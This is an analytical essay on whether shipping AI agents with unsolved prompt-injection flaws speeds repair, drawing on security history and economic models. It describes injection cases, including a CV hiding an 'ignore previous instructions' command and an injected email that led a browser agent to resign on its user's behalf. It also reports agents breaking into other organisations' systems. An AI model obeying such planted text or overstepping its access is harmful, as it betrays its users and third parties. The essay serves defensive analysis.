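# Does releasing software with a known, unsolved security flaw speed up its repair?

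## Known flaws, fixes and the decision to release

A security vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker make software do something its owner did not intend, such as reveal a customer list or delete a file. Nearly every large program has some. Developers usually learn of them after release, from researchers or attacks, and release fixes one at a time. Occasionally a developer knows before release that a product has a flaw nobody can repair, and has to decide whether to release the product anyway.

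Companies that sell AI agents (AI systems that browse, send email or run commands for a user) now have to decide whether to release products with a known, unsolved security flaw. The flaw is prompt injection, in which an outsider writes instructions into a web page or an email and the AI model that reads the text follows them. One defence of releasing anyway, called the shipping argument here, is that release leads to the flaw's repair. According to this argument, wide use brings in money, data about attacks and research that a product kept in the laboratory would not attract, and this leads to security work that would otherwise come later or never. This causal claim depends on several smaller ones, for instance that wide use teaches developers something and that a fix exists to be found. The history of older software gives some means of checking it.

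### One bug, a class of bugs, and two kinds of repair

A simple flaw in the American telephone network of the 1960s illustrates the main distinctions. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) describes how a caller who played a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone could make free calls. A plastic whistle from breakfast cereal boxes happened to produce the right note. Other callers faked the tones that signalled coins dropping, or those that repair equipment used.

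AT&T could respond to any of these tricks it knew about, and it sometimes changed the tones, made them more complicated or tried to keep them secret. But the network sent its control signals down the same line as callers' voices, so anyone who could make a sound could potentially give a command. All the tricks depended on that shared line, and together they make up a *vulnerability class*, a family of flaws with one underlying cause, as opposed to a single bug that one patch removes.

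Changing the tones was a *mitigation*, a measure that makes attacks rarer, harder or less harmful but leaves the cause in place. A *fix* removes the cause of a vulnerability class wherever someone applies it. For the telephone network, the fix was Signaling System 7, which became a standard in the 1980s. It sent control commands on a separate channel from the voices, so callers could no longer control the network by whistling tones.

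The attacks came before the fix, but the order alone does not show that fraud forced the repair. Schneier's essay says the fix had to wait until AT&T redesigned its switches to handle data packets as well as voice, which suggests that other engineering needs may have set the date. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) also use the telephone as an analogy in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, but expressly decline to claim that it explains why engineers designed the new system. The same caution applies to every case in which a flawed product spread and somebody eventually repaired it.

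*Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI, explains that the CVE list labels each individual vulnerability in a particular product, while the CWE list classifies the underlying weaknesses. The distinction changes what a developer sets out to do. In *Categorically Unsafe Software*, an essay published by CISA, Lord, Cable and Zabierek contrast a developer who asks how to fix one defect with a developer who asks how to prevent all similar ones. They think many companies have prioritized the first question, repairing defects that turn up on customers' systems without changing the design.

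Security writers use "mitigation" loosely. CISA and the FBI, for example, apply it to a programming technique that they say eliminates a whole class of flaw. Under the definitions above, that technique is a fix.

### Data that ends up as an instruction

The telephone network carried control signals and voices on the same line, and much computer insecurity has a similar cause. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, puts the misreading of data as code at the core of many security problems. A program takes input from an outsider that it should only store, display or search, but part of that input ends up where the program looks for commands, and the program executes it.

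In a buffer overflow, for example, an attacker sends a string longer than the space set aside for it, and the excess overwrites memory that controls what the program does next. In cross-site scripting, text an attacker submits to a website runs as code in another visitor's browser. Fixes for both kinds of flaw keep data separate from instructions.

Prompt injection looks like another flaw of this kind. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) who signs as David C, gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a language model to score whether CVs meet the requirements. The system adds each candidate's CV, as data, to the same prompt as its instruction. One candidate has hidden text in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for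 interview. The text might be white on a white page or in one-point type, so a human reader doesn't see it, but the software that extracts text from the file passes it to the model with the rest. If the model follows the hidden text, it is treating data as an instruction.

*Prompt injection* is text that an AI model is given to process but follows as an instruction. It is *indirect* when an outsider plants the text in a web page, email or file, as the candidate does here without accessing the recruiter's system. David C doubts that prompt injection closely resembles other injection flaws, because language models have no built-in boundary between data and instructions that a fix could enforce.

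Some applicants do hide text in their CVs, but it is rarely an instruction. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 CVs from the recruiting company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, about 1%, as containing hidden material aimed at screening software. More than 90% of those contained no instructions, only hidden material such as lists of skills and invented experience. This is an old trick against keyword searches, and it appears in the data as early as 2019, before screening by language model was common. Zhang and colleagues count both kinds of hidden text as prompt injection. The narrower definition used here covers only instructions, which by their percentages appeared in roughly 140 CVs, or one in 1,400.

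### Agents and the confused deputy

If the trick works on the recruiter's model, the CV gets a wrong score, but a person may still read it before anyone gets the job. There is much less chance to catch the error with an *agent*, an AI system that acts through tools as well as answering. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe agentic computing as AI models interacting with computer systems for human users "by calling tools in a loop". The tools might be a browser, an email account or a command line. The model writes a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result as text before writing its next request.

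In that loop, an attacker's text gets in when the agent reads it, and the attacker can then use the agent's tools. Narisetty and colleagues describe the damage from a chatbot as a bad sentence, but an agent can leak a record, delete a row or transfer money.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration attack on Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. An automated attacker that OpenAI had trained to find weaknesses in Atlas wrote an email containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed the instructions, and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. David C's rule of thumb for designers is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools.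 The danger therefore varies a great deal between products that share the same model and weakness, depending on what the developer has connected.

Security engineers had a name for this kind of accident long before language models. A *confused deputy* is a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that turns written code into something a computer can run, had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but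 the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy attributes the flaw to the compiler having authority from two sources, its own and the customer's, and no way to mark which one a given request relied on. Hardy favoured fixing this with a capability, a token that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. A customer who could not write to the billing file would have had no such token to give the compiler.

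An agent with access to a user's accounts is in the compiler's position, except that anyone who can send an email can make requests of it in ordinary prose. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by six national cyber agencies, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool in its workflow can use the agent to alter contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions. David C thinks the confused deputy is a better model for prompt injection than older flaws that confuse data with instructions, but adds that engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, while a language model is "inherently confusable".

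### What counts as known and unsolved

The shipping argument concerns one particular situation, and it is easy to slide from it into others where the argument is either trivially true or beside the point. A flaw is *known and unsolved* at a given release if all of the following hold:

- The developer knows that the product has a flaw of a certain class and that attackers could exploit it.
- Nobody has a fix that would leave the product able to do its job.
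- The possible harm is serious enough that the developer or its users would want a fix if there were one.

A flaw still counts as unsolved even if good mitigations exist. The definition specifies that the product must still do its job because a drastic remedy is nearly always available. For example, an email agent that never reads email from strangers is safe from strangers' emails, but it isn't very useful. The definition applies to each release separately, since each new version is a new decision, and a flaw that nobody knew about in version one may be well known by version three.

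Hardy's compiler does not meet the first condition. The code that wrote the debugging file was originally correct. It became dangerous only when Tymshare later gave the compiler extra permissions, and nobody noticed the danger. Release may well reveal such flaws, but the developer never chose to ship them.

SQL injection, an attack on databases, does not meet the second condition for most of its history. According to CISA and the FBI, the widely used database system MySQL has offered a technique that can eliminate the flaw since 2004, yet the flaw was still on lists of the most dangerous and most stubborn software weaknesses in 2023. Lord and colleagues report that most of the 13 "unforgivable" vulnerabilities that the research organisation MITRE listed in 2007 were still present in some form in its 2023 analysis. People had known for years how to prevent most of these classes at scale, so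 the affected products did not need further research.

A developer may also know of a flaw, have no fix, and reasonably not be very concerned, because little can go wrong. The third condition separates these cases from more harmful ones, and prompt injection can be either. A model that summarises public web pages and has no other tools can produce a misleading summary, but the same model with a bank login could do much more harm. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which in effect means keeping to cases where little can go wrong.

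When OpenAI launched Atlas, a general-purpose agent, in October 2025, its security chief, Dane Stuckey, listed protections that included a mode in which the agent works without the user's logins and another that keeps the user watching on sensitive sites (Fortune, 2025), so the company knew of the risk at release. That December, OpenAI called prompt injection "an open challenge" and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. It also said a successful attack could hypothetically send money or delete files in the cloud. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a foundation that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, still called it an "unresolved problem", according to *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026). A month later, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within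 ten days, all through the same flaw. Patching those four routes would not remove the underlying flaw.

### Who bears the harm, and who changes the settings

Whether a known flaw gets repaired also depends partly on *externalities*, the harms of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. If hidden text gets a weak candidate an interview, some of the harm falls on the honest applicant who lost the place, who had no say in which screening software the recruiter bought or how its maker built it. CISA and the FBI complain more generally that most of the harm from manufacturers' decisions not to build security in falls on customers, the economy and national security. A developer who does not feel the harm has less reason to spend money preventing it.

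A *secure default* is a setting that protects users who change nothing. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that most users never change a product's original settings, so the maker in effect chooses for them. OpenAI sensibly advises using Atlas without logins wherever a task allows it, but this protects only the users who follow the advice.

Four older cases supply the evidence on what happens after a flawed product spreads:

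- SQL injection lets an attacker type database commands into something like a web form and have the site's database run them.
- Memory-unsafe programming languages, chiefly C and C++, allow a program to read or write outside the memory meant for it, an error that attackers can use to take the program over.
- Macro viruses are small programs inside office documents that run when someone opens the document and copy themselves into other documents.
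- Web cookies are short pieces of text that a site stores in a visitor's browser and receives back later, and advertisers present on many sites can use them to follow one person from site to site.

These cases fit the definition unevenly. Memory-unsafe languages probably come closest, since safer languages were available for new programs but offered no easy way to repair the enormous amount of existing code. SQL injection had a fix early, so it is more useful for studying whether developers adopt one. With macro viruses, the software's maker could have turned macros off by default at any time, but this would have inconvenienced customers who relied on them. Cookies are the loosest fit. They don't involve data being treated as instructions, the harm is surveillance more than intrusion, and browser makers knew how to block the tracking. They mainly test whether a repair gets harder once other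 businesses depend on the flaw.

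## The argument for releasing anyway, premise by premise

Peter Steinberger has stated the argument for shipping unusually plainly. He built OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes orders through chat apps such as WhatsApp. In February 2026, when OpenClaw had suddenly become famous, the interviewer Lex Fridman suggested to him that prompt injection was still an open problem. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger agreed and listed some mitigations. He then said that he had shown the world a need, so more people would research the problem, and "eventually we'll figure it out".

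Steinberger was making a forecast more than defending his decision to release. But the forecast contains a causal chain, in which demand for the product attracts researchers, who then find an answer. He had already seen part of this happen. Security researchers were all taking his project apart at once, which he found annoying but also described as "free security research". Most of them didn't send repairs, but one did, and Steinberger more or less hired him.

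OpenAI has for years made a broader case for *iterative deployment*, which means releasing gradually more capable systems and using what happens with each one to make the next safer. In 2022, it wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have, partly because misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it expected AI to become dangerous in one sudden jump and thought developers should be extremely cautious beforehand. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

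OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in November 2026. He said that incidents in which OpenAI's agents had got out of control and broken into other organisations' systems were part of a learning process, and that facing reality is the only known way to make the technology safe. His remarks are taken from 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese report of a New York Times story.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also treats release as a way to learn about security, but its release was much smaller. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* announced in August 2025 that 1,000 subscribers would get a browser agent, because the company's own tests could not reproduce everything people do and encounter on the web. Anthropic held back a wider release until it could make attacks succeed less often.

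### Older versions of the argument

The best-known precursor of this argument is Gabriel's essay *The Rise of Worse is Better*, published in the magazine *AI Expert* in 1991. Gabriel tried to explain why the operating system Unix and the language C had spread everywhere while Lisp, a more carefully designed language, had not. Unix and C were simple to build, so they ran on small, cheap machines, and they did perhaps 50% to 80% of what people wanted. Once they had spread, far more experts wanted to improve C compilers than Lisp compilers. Gabriel's advice was to release half of the right thing first, let it spread like a virus, and improve it to 90% once people were hooked.

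Gabriel wrote about what software can do and said little about attackers. A missing feature is an inconvenience, but a security flaw attracts people who profit from it. He conceded that users of software released this way learn to accept less, and that its programmers learn to sacrifice "some safety" for speed. He also accepted that the half released first has to be basically right, and he thought C, his success story, failed that test as a language for AI software. C is also one of the two main memory-unsafe languages.

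Gabriel later attacked his own essay in *Worse is Better is Worse*, written under the pen name Bourbaki. He calls the advice "corrosive" and denies that Unix ever beat a better rival in a direct contest. On the PDP-11, the inexpensive computer its designers wrote it for, the main alternative was much worse. If that is right, we can infer little from the spread of Unix about whether releasing half-finished work is a good idea.

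The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued that publicity, as opposed to release, gets flaws repaired. His *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* recounts how software companies ignored researchers who reported flaws privately. When researchers announced a flaw without the details, companies called it theoretical. They started fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Schneier argues that vendors treat flaws as a public relations problem because flaws are largely an externality, and that publication makes that problem worse. Microsoft's Scott Culp disagreed and called publishing the details "information anarchy", as Schneier (2001) reported in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*. Culp thought everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves and stopped arming attackers.

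Even if Schneier is right, his argument is about products already on sale, with flaws the vendor could patch if it wanted to. It is not a reason to release a product with a flaw the vendor can't repair. Schneier also says he does not want to live in a world where companies can knowingly sell software full of holes.

Anderson's *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) explains why companies release software first and secure it later, without recommending that they do so. Many software products become more valuable to each user as more people use them. The first copy is expensive to make, later copies cost almost nothing, and it is hard for customers to switch. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so entering early is a large advantage. Anderson therefore calls it perfectly rational for a firm to think "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A new platform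 also needs applications from outside developers, and security makes their work harder, so the platform's owner has a reason to leave it out. Companies would therefore ship early whether or not this helped security, so the fact that they do is not evidence that it helps.

### Three claims and six premises

Someone defending a release may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that release is tolerable because the product does more good than the flaw does harm. A stronger one is that release speeds repair, which is roughly what Steinberger and OpenAI's written statements say. The strongest is that *only* release brings repair. Altman's remark comes close to this, although facing reality could include a small, closely watched trial.

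The claims draw on six premises:

- **Learning:** wide use yields knowledge about attacks that testing before release would not.
- **Incentive:** demand and visible harm make those who could repair the flaw spend on repairing it.
- **Fix:** a fix or an adequate mitigation exists to be found, and spending finds it.
- **Uptake:** once found, the repair reaches the products already in use.
- **Loss:** the harm done in the meantime is bounded and worth bearing.
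- **Comparison:** holding back or releasing in stages would not have brought the same repair as soon with less harm.

Someone who argues only that release is tolerable needs the loss premise but doesn't have to show that the flaw might be repaired. If no repair is coming, though, "the meantime" lasts as long as people use the product, and the harm has to be bearable that whole time.

The claim that release speeds repair requires either the learning premise or the incentive premise, because something about release has to cause the extra work. It also requires the fix and uptake premises, or the extra work accomplishes nothing. A developer who uses this causal claim to justify a wide release needs the loss and comparison premises too. The justification therefore depends on at least five premises, and if five independent premises are each 80% likely, the chance that all of them are true is only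 about a third.

The claim that only release leads to repair needs a much stronger comparison premise, that no laboratory, pilot or law could have produced the necessary knowledge or money. As a general claim about software, it is false if developers have repaired even one class of flaw without relying on release.

### Objections and replies

OpenAI's work on its Atlas browser counts against the learning premise. The automated attacker that wrote the resignation-letter email also found methods that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing campaign or in outside reports. It can rehearse an attack in simulation and read the target model's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do. OpenAI says it is now discovering new attack strategies before criminals use them. If so, much of the learning doesn't require a public release. Anthropic would answer that testers can't foresee what people will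 ask for, which sites they will visit or what real attacks will look like. This is plausible, but it only supports a release to some real users.

More use can also reveal more bugs without making anyone much safer. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours will find about 10,000, but there is only a 1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but those figures would require 100 million hours.) One exception he mentions is a single repair that removes a large share of the bugs at once. Knowledge about attacks is therefore far more useful if it leads to a fix for a whole class of them than if it adds to a list of attacks to block.

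In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, Kolter, who sits on OpenAI's board and founded the AI security company Gray Swan, makes the best case for the incentive premise. He thinks prompt injection is the one thing blocking widespread adoption of agents, because companies won't use an agent that occasionally leaks their data. Developers therefore have a clear business reason to fix it. But they already have that reason before release, if they can't sell the product until it is safe. The pressure drops if customers buy it anyway, as they might if they have learned to expect less, like the users Gabriel describes.

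Defenders could reply that real revenue pays for more research than hoped-for revenue, and that outsiders can't examine an unreleased prototype. Visible harm also sometimes prompts repairs. Anderson describes how banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands made customers who disputed a cash-machine withdrawal prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. The banks grew careless, and only epidemics of fraud ended their complacency. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying, and American banks suffered much less fraud while spending less on security. Making banks liable seems to have worked better than letting fraud spread until they acted.

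The incentive also has to reach whoever can make the repair. OpenClaw runs on models that other companies build. Steinberger can limit what his agent is allowed to do and warn users against weak models, which are easier to trick. But he can't retrain the strong ones, so the need he has demonstrated has to motivate the companies that can.

Demand can fund the search for a fix, but it can't guarantee that one exists. OpenAI doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection, and even Kolter, who sees good progress, says nobody knows how to fix it yet. Defenders can still reduce the risk, and their methods are improving. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that better safeguards had cut the success rate of its test attacks on browser agents running Claude Sonnet 4 from 10.7% to 2.0%, but added that even a 1% rate is a meaningful risk. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in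 *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas*, calls stopping 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security, because a motivated attacker will look for the ones that still work.

A repair also has to reach people who already have the product, and Gabriel's main example suggests how this can go wrong. When something interrupted a program's request to Unix, the system sometimes returned an error code, which the program had to check for before trying again. The Unix side thought programmers could easily add the check. Many evidently didn't, since a Unix program could crash when a user interrupted and then resumed it, as Bourbaki's essay points out. OpenClaw has a similar problem with its users. Some put a control page on the public internet, against the documentation's instructions. Others asked Steinberger what a terminal was, then installed the agent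 even though he advised them to wait.

The uptake premise seems much more plausible for agents that a vendor runs centrally. OpenAI trained a hardened model against its latest attacks and sent it to every Atlas user. Willison is sceptical of browser agents in general, but he likes that OpenAI can watch its whole user base for new attacks and block them quickly. He is less hopeful about users protecting themselves. OpenAI's Dane Stuckey compared prompt injection to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said everyone should understand responsible use. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses, and thinks protection against them has worked much better on phones, which tightly restrict what software can do.

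The loss premise is hard to defend when nobody knows how long the repair will take. The harm from each attack may also grow. Fridman suggested that smarter models will be harder to trick but able to do more damage once tricked, and Steinberger agreed. Developers can reply that they limit exposure. Anthropic, for example, blocked its pilot agent from financial sites and asked for testers whose computers held nothing sensitive. OpenAI says in its statement on iterative deployment that it may restrict a model to trusted users or constrained settings if the risks become unacceptable even relative to the benefits. The dispute is then whether a particular agent has reached that point, and whether the people who would bear the losses have any say.

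### Pilots, bounties and disclosure

The comparison premise is easy to overlook because defenders of release tend to compare it with keeping a product in the laboratory, although there are several options in between. A wide release, which makes the product available to anyone, brings in revenue, real users and real attackers, but it exposes everyone at once and may be hard to reverse. In a limited pilot, the developer chooses the users, watches what happens and can stop.

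Anthropic opened its browser agent to all Max subscribers about three months after starting with 1,000 of them, and said that better resistance to attack had informed the decision. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the pilot, because Anthropic's own testers were attacking the agent throughout. The role of use is clearer in OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes failures that the company's tests had missed but that surfaced during limited, monitored internal use. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and safeguards based on those failures, and cites the episode as support for iterative deployment. The episode supports learning from use, but the public never had the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) likewise treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their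 own safeguards.

In a bug bounty, which is narrower still, the developer pays outsiders to find and report flaws, and they can work on test accounts that contain nothing worth stealing. Gray Swan runs a similar public arena where people attack models that AI companies have submitted. Developers can learn about attacks from bounties and contests without exposing customers, but these programs don't bring in the sales revenue that might pay for a repair.

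Public disclosure means publishing the details of a flaw, regardless of who found it or how many people use the product. Schneier says disclosure works by embarrassing a vendor into releasing a patch, but this is difficult when no patch exists. *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* argues that blocking one malicious prompt does little because another turns up, often on the same day. The essay still favours publishing successful attacks so that users can see the risk and vendors face scrutiny for how much power they give their agents. This kind of disclosure might lead a vendor to release a less powerful agent, which is close to the opposite of what the argument for releasing anyway supports.

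The best reply from defenders of wide release is probably that a thousand pilot users aren't worth a criminal's time, so a pilot can't show what attackers will do when there are millions. This has some force, but it supports expanding in stages and watching for attacks at each one. Defenders can also reply that rivals will release anyway. Anthropic cited the arrival of other browser agents as a reason for urgency, and a developer that holds back alone may protect very few people. That may excuse a release, but it doesn't show that the release speeds repair.

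### Two invented cases

Suppose a company sells a bookkeeping agent that pays invoices, and an attacker can plant text in an invoice that makes the agent send the customer's money to the attacker. Fifty attacks succeed each year and each costs a customer $20,000, so customers lose $1 million a year. They know what happened and blame the vendor. Each attack costs the vendor $5,000 in cancelled subscriptions, or $250,000 a year.

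The shipping argument is fairly strong here because victims report the attacks, the vendor has a reason to act, and customers will want the repair. But suppose a mitigation that stops the attacks would cost the vendor $500,000 a year and save customers $1 million. The vendor would lose money by paying for it unless its contracts required it to refund the victims. In that case, the mitigation would save the vendor $500,000 a year, because it would otherwise owe $1 million in refunds.

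The same $1 million loss could instead fall on strangers. The planted text could make the agent email false payment demands, from the customer's real address, to firms that have never heard of the vendor. The customers would notice no loss, so hardly any of them would cancel. The victims would see a fraudulent email but not know that an agent sent it, so the vendor would learn little. Customers would even have a reason to switch off the mitigation if it slowed the agent down. Anderson, drawing on the economist Hal Varian, observes that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers but are unlikely to spend even $1 to stop attackers from using those computers against Amazon or Microsoft.

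In this second case, wider use multiplies the harm and puts almost no pressure on anyone to repair the flaw. The pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as from a researcher who traces the emails back to the agent and publishes the finding, or from a law that makes the vendor pay. Similarly, Varian proposed that when hijacked computers flood a website with traffic, the operators of the networks it comes from should bear the cost, because they can press their users to install protection. Such a rule could apply from the first day of sale, before any strangers had lost money.

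## When it is rational to wait for attacks before spending on security

A company that releases a product with known weaknesses can pay for protection immediately or wait until attackers show where it is needed. Several economic models show that waiting can cost the company less. These models quantify two premises of the shipping argument: how much a defender learns from real attacks, and when a defender will pay to act on what it has learned.

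### The attacker takes the cheapest route

Böhme and Moore (2010) describe one such model, which they call the iterated weakest link and first presented in 2009. A defender owns something valuable that attackers could reach by many routes, and can block any route at a known price. In each round, the defender decides which routes to block. The attacker then uses the cheapest route still open, or doesn't attack if none would make a profit. The attacker knows what each route costs, but the defender has only estimates and may misjudge which is cheapest.

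British banks had this problem with payment cards. When they replaced signatures with chips and PINs, fraud in shops fell, as they had expected. But criminals went on cloning British cards and used the clones to withdraw money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protections. Fraud by phone and online, where nobody had to present the card, also rose far more than the banks had forecast. Many banks then gave customers devices that check the PIN for online payments too.

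The figures in Böhme and Moore's example could describe an online music store. The store's asset is worth $1 million and returns $50,000 per round. A successful attack takes $25,000 from the store. The attacker has 25 possible routes. The cheapest costs the attacker $15,000, and each of the others costs $1,000 more than the one before. Blocking a route costs the store $1,500, which follows from the rate of return Böhme and Moore report.

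Suppose first that the store knows the attacker's costs exactly. An attacker using the eleventh route would spend $25,000 and just break even, and one using the twelfth would lose money. The store therefore needs 11 defences, which cost $16,500 and leave it with $33,500. If it spends nothing and accepts the attacks, it keeps $25,000. Cheaper, partial protection is worse than either option. If the store blocks only five routes, the attacker uses the sixth, and the store pays for the defences and still suffers the loss, which leaves it with $17,500.

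Uncertainty changes the answer, which then depends heavily on whether the store can spend again later. The table shows Böhme and Moore's results for a store that must choose its defences once and for a store that can add more after each attack. The return on security spending is the loss avoided minus the cost of the defences, as a percentage of that cost.

| Uncertainty about attack costs | 0 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
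|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One chance to invest** | | | | |
| Defences bought | 11 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 2.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 31.2% | none | none |
| **Repeated chances to invest** | | | | |
| Defences bought in advance | 11 | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Rounds with an attack | 0% | 6.1% | 15.7% | 32.7% |
| Return on security spending | 51.5% | 52.8% | 35.2% | 18.9% |

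A store that can invest only once buys an extra defence as a precaution when it is slightly uncertain, but buys none when it is very uncertain, because blocking so many routes would no longer be worth the cost. A store that can invest repeatedly buys fewer defences at the start and lets attacks reveal the gaps. At uncertainty level 1, it suffers attacks in 6.1% of rounds, compared with 2.4% for the store that invests once, but it wastes less money and earns a better return. At levels 4 and 8, it defends itself only because it can wait.

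This supports the learning premise, but not in the case shown in the first column. When the store already knows which routes are cheapest, waiting gains it nothing, and the two policies are identical. A developer who knows that its agent is open to prompt injection is partly in that position. It already knows that the flaw exists, but it may be unsure whether attackers will use emails or web pages and which of the agent's tools they will target, so it could learn from attacks where to put its mitigations. Böhme and Moore also found that when defences need a large initial outlay, a moderately uncertain defender should buy more of them in advance.

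### If the defence can fail

The music store example assumes that a blocked route stays blocked. That suits Böhme and Moore's purpose, which was to explain why firms underinvest even against threats "for which defenses exist", but it doesn't suit a flaw that nobody can fix.

Böhme and Moore did not do the following calculation, but it uses their figures. Suppose the $16,500 package stops the attacks in a given round with probability *p*, and otherwise the store loses $25,000 as before. The store's expected return is then:

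$50,000 − $16,500 − (1 − *p*) × $25,000

Without any defence, the store would keep $25,000. The package costs $16,500 and saves another $25,000 if it works, so it is worth buying only if *p*, the probability that it works, exceeds 0.66. If the package works 90% of the time, the store expects to keep $31,000. If it works half the time, the store expects to keep $21,000 and would do better to accept the attacks.

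A store whose best available defence falls below that line will rationally spend nothing on it, however many attacks it sees. The store can learn from attacks exactly where it is weak and still have no reason to buy protection. It might pay for research into a better defence, but it would be gambling that the fix premise holds, and the model does not include such research.

Higher stakes don't necessarily justify spending before an attack either. If each attack took $50,000, all 25 routes would be profitable for the attacker, since the most expensive costs $39,000. Blocking them all would cost $37,500, so doing it in advance would be worthwhile only if *p* exceeded 0.75.

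The relevant probability is also the chance of surviving a whole round, in which an attacker may try many times. In tests, 2% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's browser agent with its improved safeguards. If each attempt in a round independently had a 2% chance of success, the agent would have about a 65% chance of surviving 21 attempts, just below the music store's threshold.

### A defender who learns from attacks

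Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009), in *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, proved a more general result in favour of waiting. They describe a system as a map of steps an attacker can take, such as breaking into a web server and then moving to a database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the steps, and spending more on a step makes it costlier to attack. The same money achieves less on a step with a larger attack surface, just as a wall of a given height takes more bricks in a wider hallway. In each round, the attacker sees how the defender has divided the budget, then chooses a path.

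Their defender knows nothing about the map and spends nothing at first. After each attack, the defender adds to a running score for every step the attacker used, and adds more for steps that are easy to defend. Each step's share of the next round's budget grows exponentially with its score, so money moves from steps that attackers ignore to those they keep using. One setting controls how fast the money moves. If it moves too fast, the defender spends everything on stopping the last attack, and if it moves too slowly, the defender hardly reacts.

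Barth and colleagues compare this learner with a rival who knows the whole map in advance and divides the same budget in the best possible way, but can't change the division later. They prove that the attacker's average profit per round against the learner exceeds the average profit against the rival by at most:

*B* √(log *E* / 2*T*) + *B* (log *E* + *w*) / *T*

Here *B* is the budget, *E* is the number of steps on the map, *T* is the number of rounds, and *w* is the average, over the steps, of one divided by the step's attack surface. Both terms shrink towards zero as *T* grows, so the learner eventually does about as well as the rival who knew everything.

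"Eventually" can be a long time. On a map with 100 steps, each with an attack surface of 1, the formula gives 104% of the budget after ten attacks, which guarantees almost nothing. After 1,000 attacks, it gives about 5%. Barth and colleagues prove a similar result for the attacker's return on each dollar spent. If five of those 100 steps are open to an outsider, it takes about 1.2 million rounds to guarantee that the attacker's return is within 10% of what it would be against the rival. A real defender may learn much faster than these worst-case guarantees, but a company can't count on that.

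The learner can also beat a defender who plans ahead but misjudges what attackers want. Suppose ten databases look equally exposed and only one holds anything worth stealing. A planner who doesn't know which one will spread the budget evenly, so only a tenth of it protects the valuable database. The learner soon sees which database attackers target and can spend the budget there.

The result depends on three conditions:

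- No single attack is catastrophic, so there is always a next round in which to use what the last one taught.
- The defender can move money from one defence to another without much loss.
- The defender sees the attacks and can work out how they happened.

A company can easily move staff from firewall rules to database permissions, but redesigning a product so that instructions and data travel separately is harder, as AT&T found with its telephone switches. The observation condition can also fail because of earlier decisions to wait. *Proactive vs. reactive investment in information security management*, a simulation study, considers organisations that build up their ability to respond only once incidents become frequent or costly enough, and identifies a self-reinforcing loop that leaves managers unaware of the risks. A company that has not paid for monitoring may see few attacks and conclude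 that it doesn't need monitoring.

The case for waiting also depends on Barth and colleagues' assumption that every dollar spent defending a step makes it costlier to attack. For a flaw with no good defence, a dollar might buy very little protection.

### Repeated repair in AI systems

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, ask when finding and repairing attacks one after another is enough to protect an AI system, using prompt injection as an example. Developers will eventually repair every working attack if the number of such attacks is finite, each has at least some fixed chance of being discovered in every round, developers repair every attack that is discovered, and later updates never undo earlier repairs.

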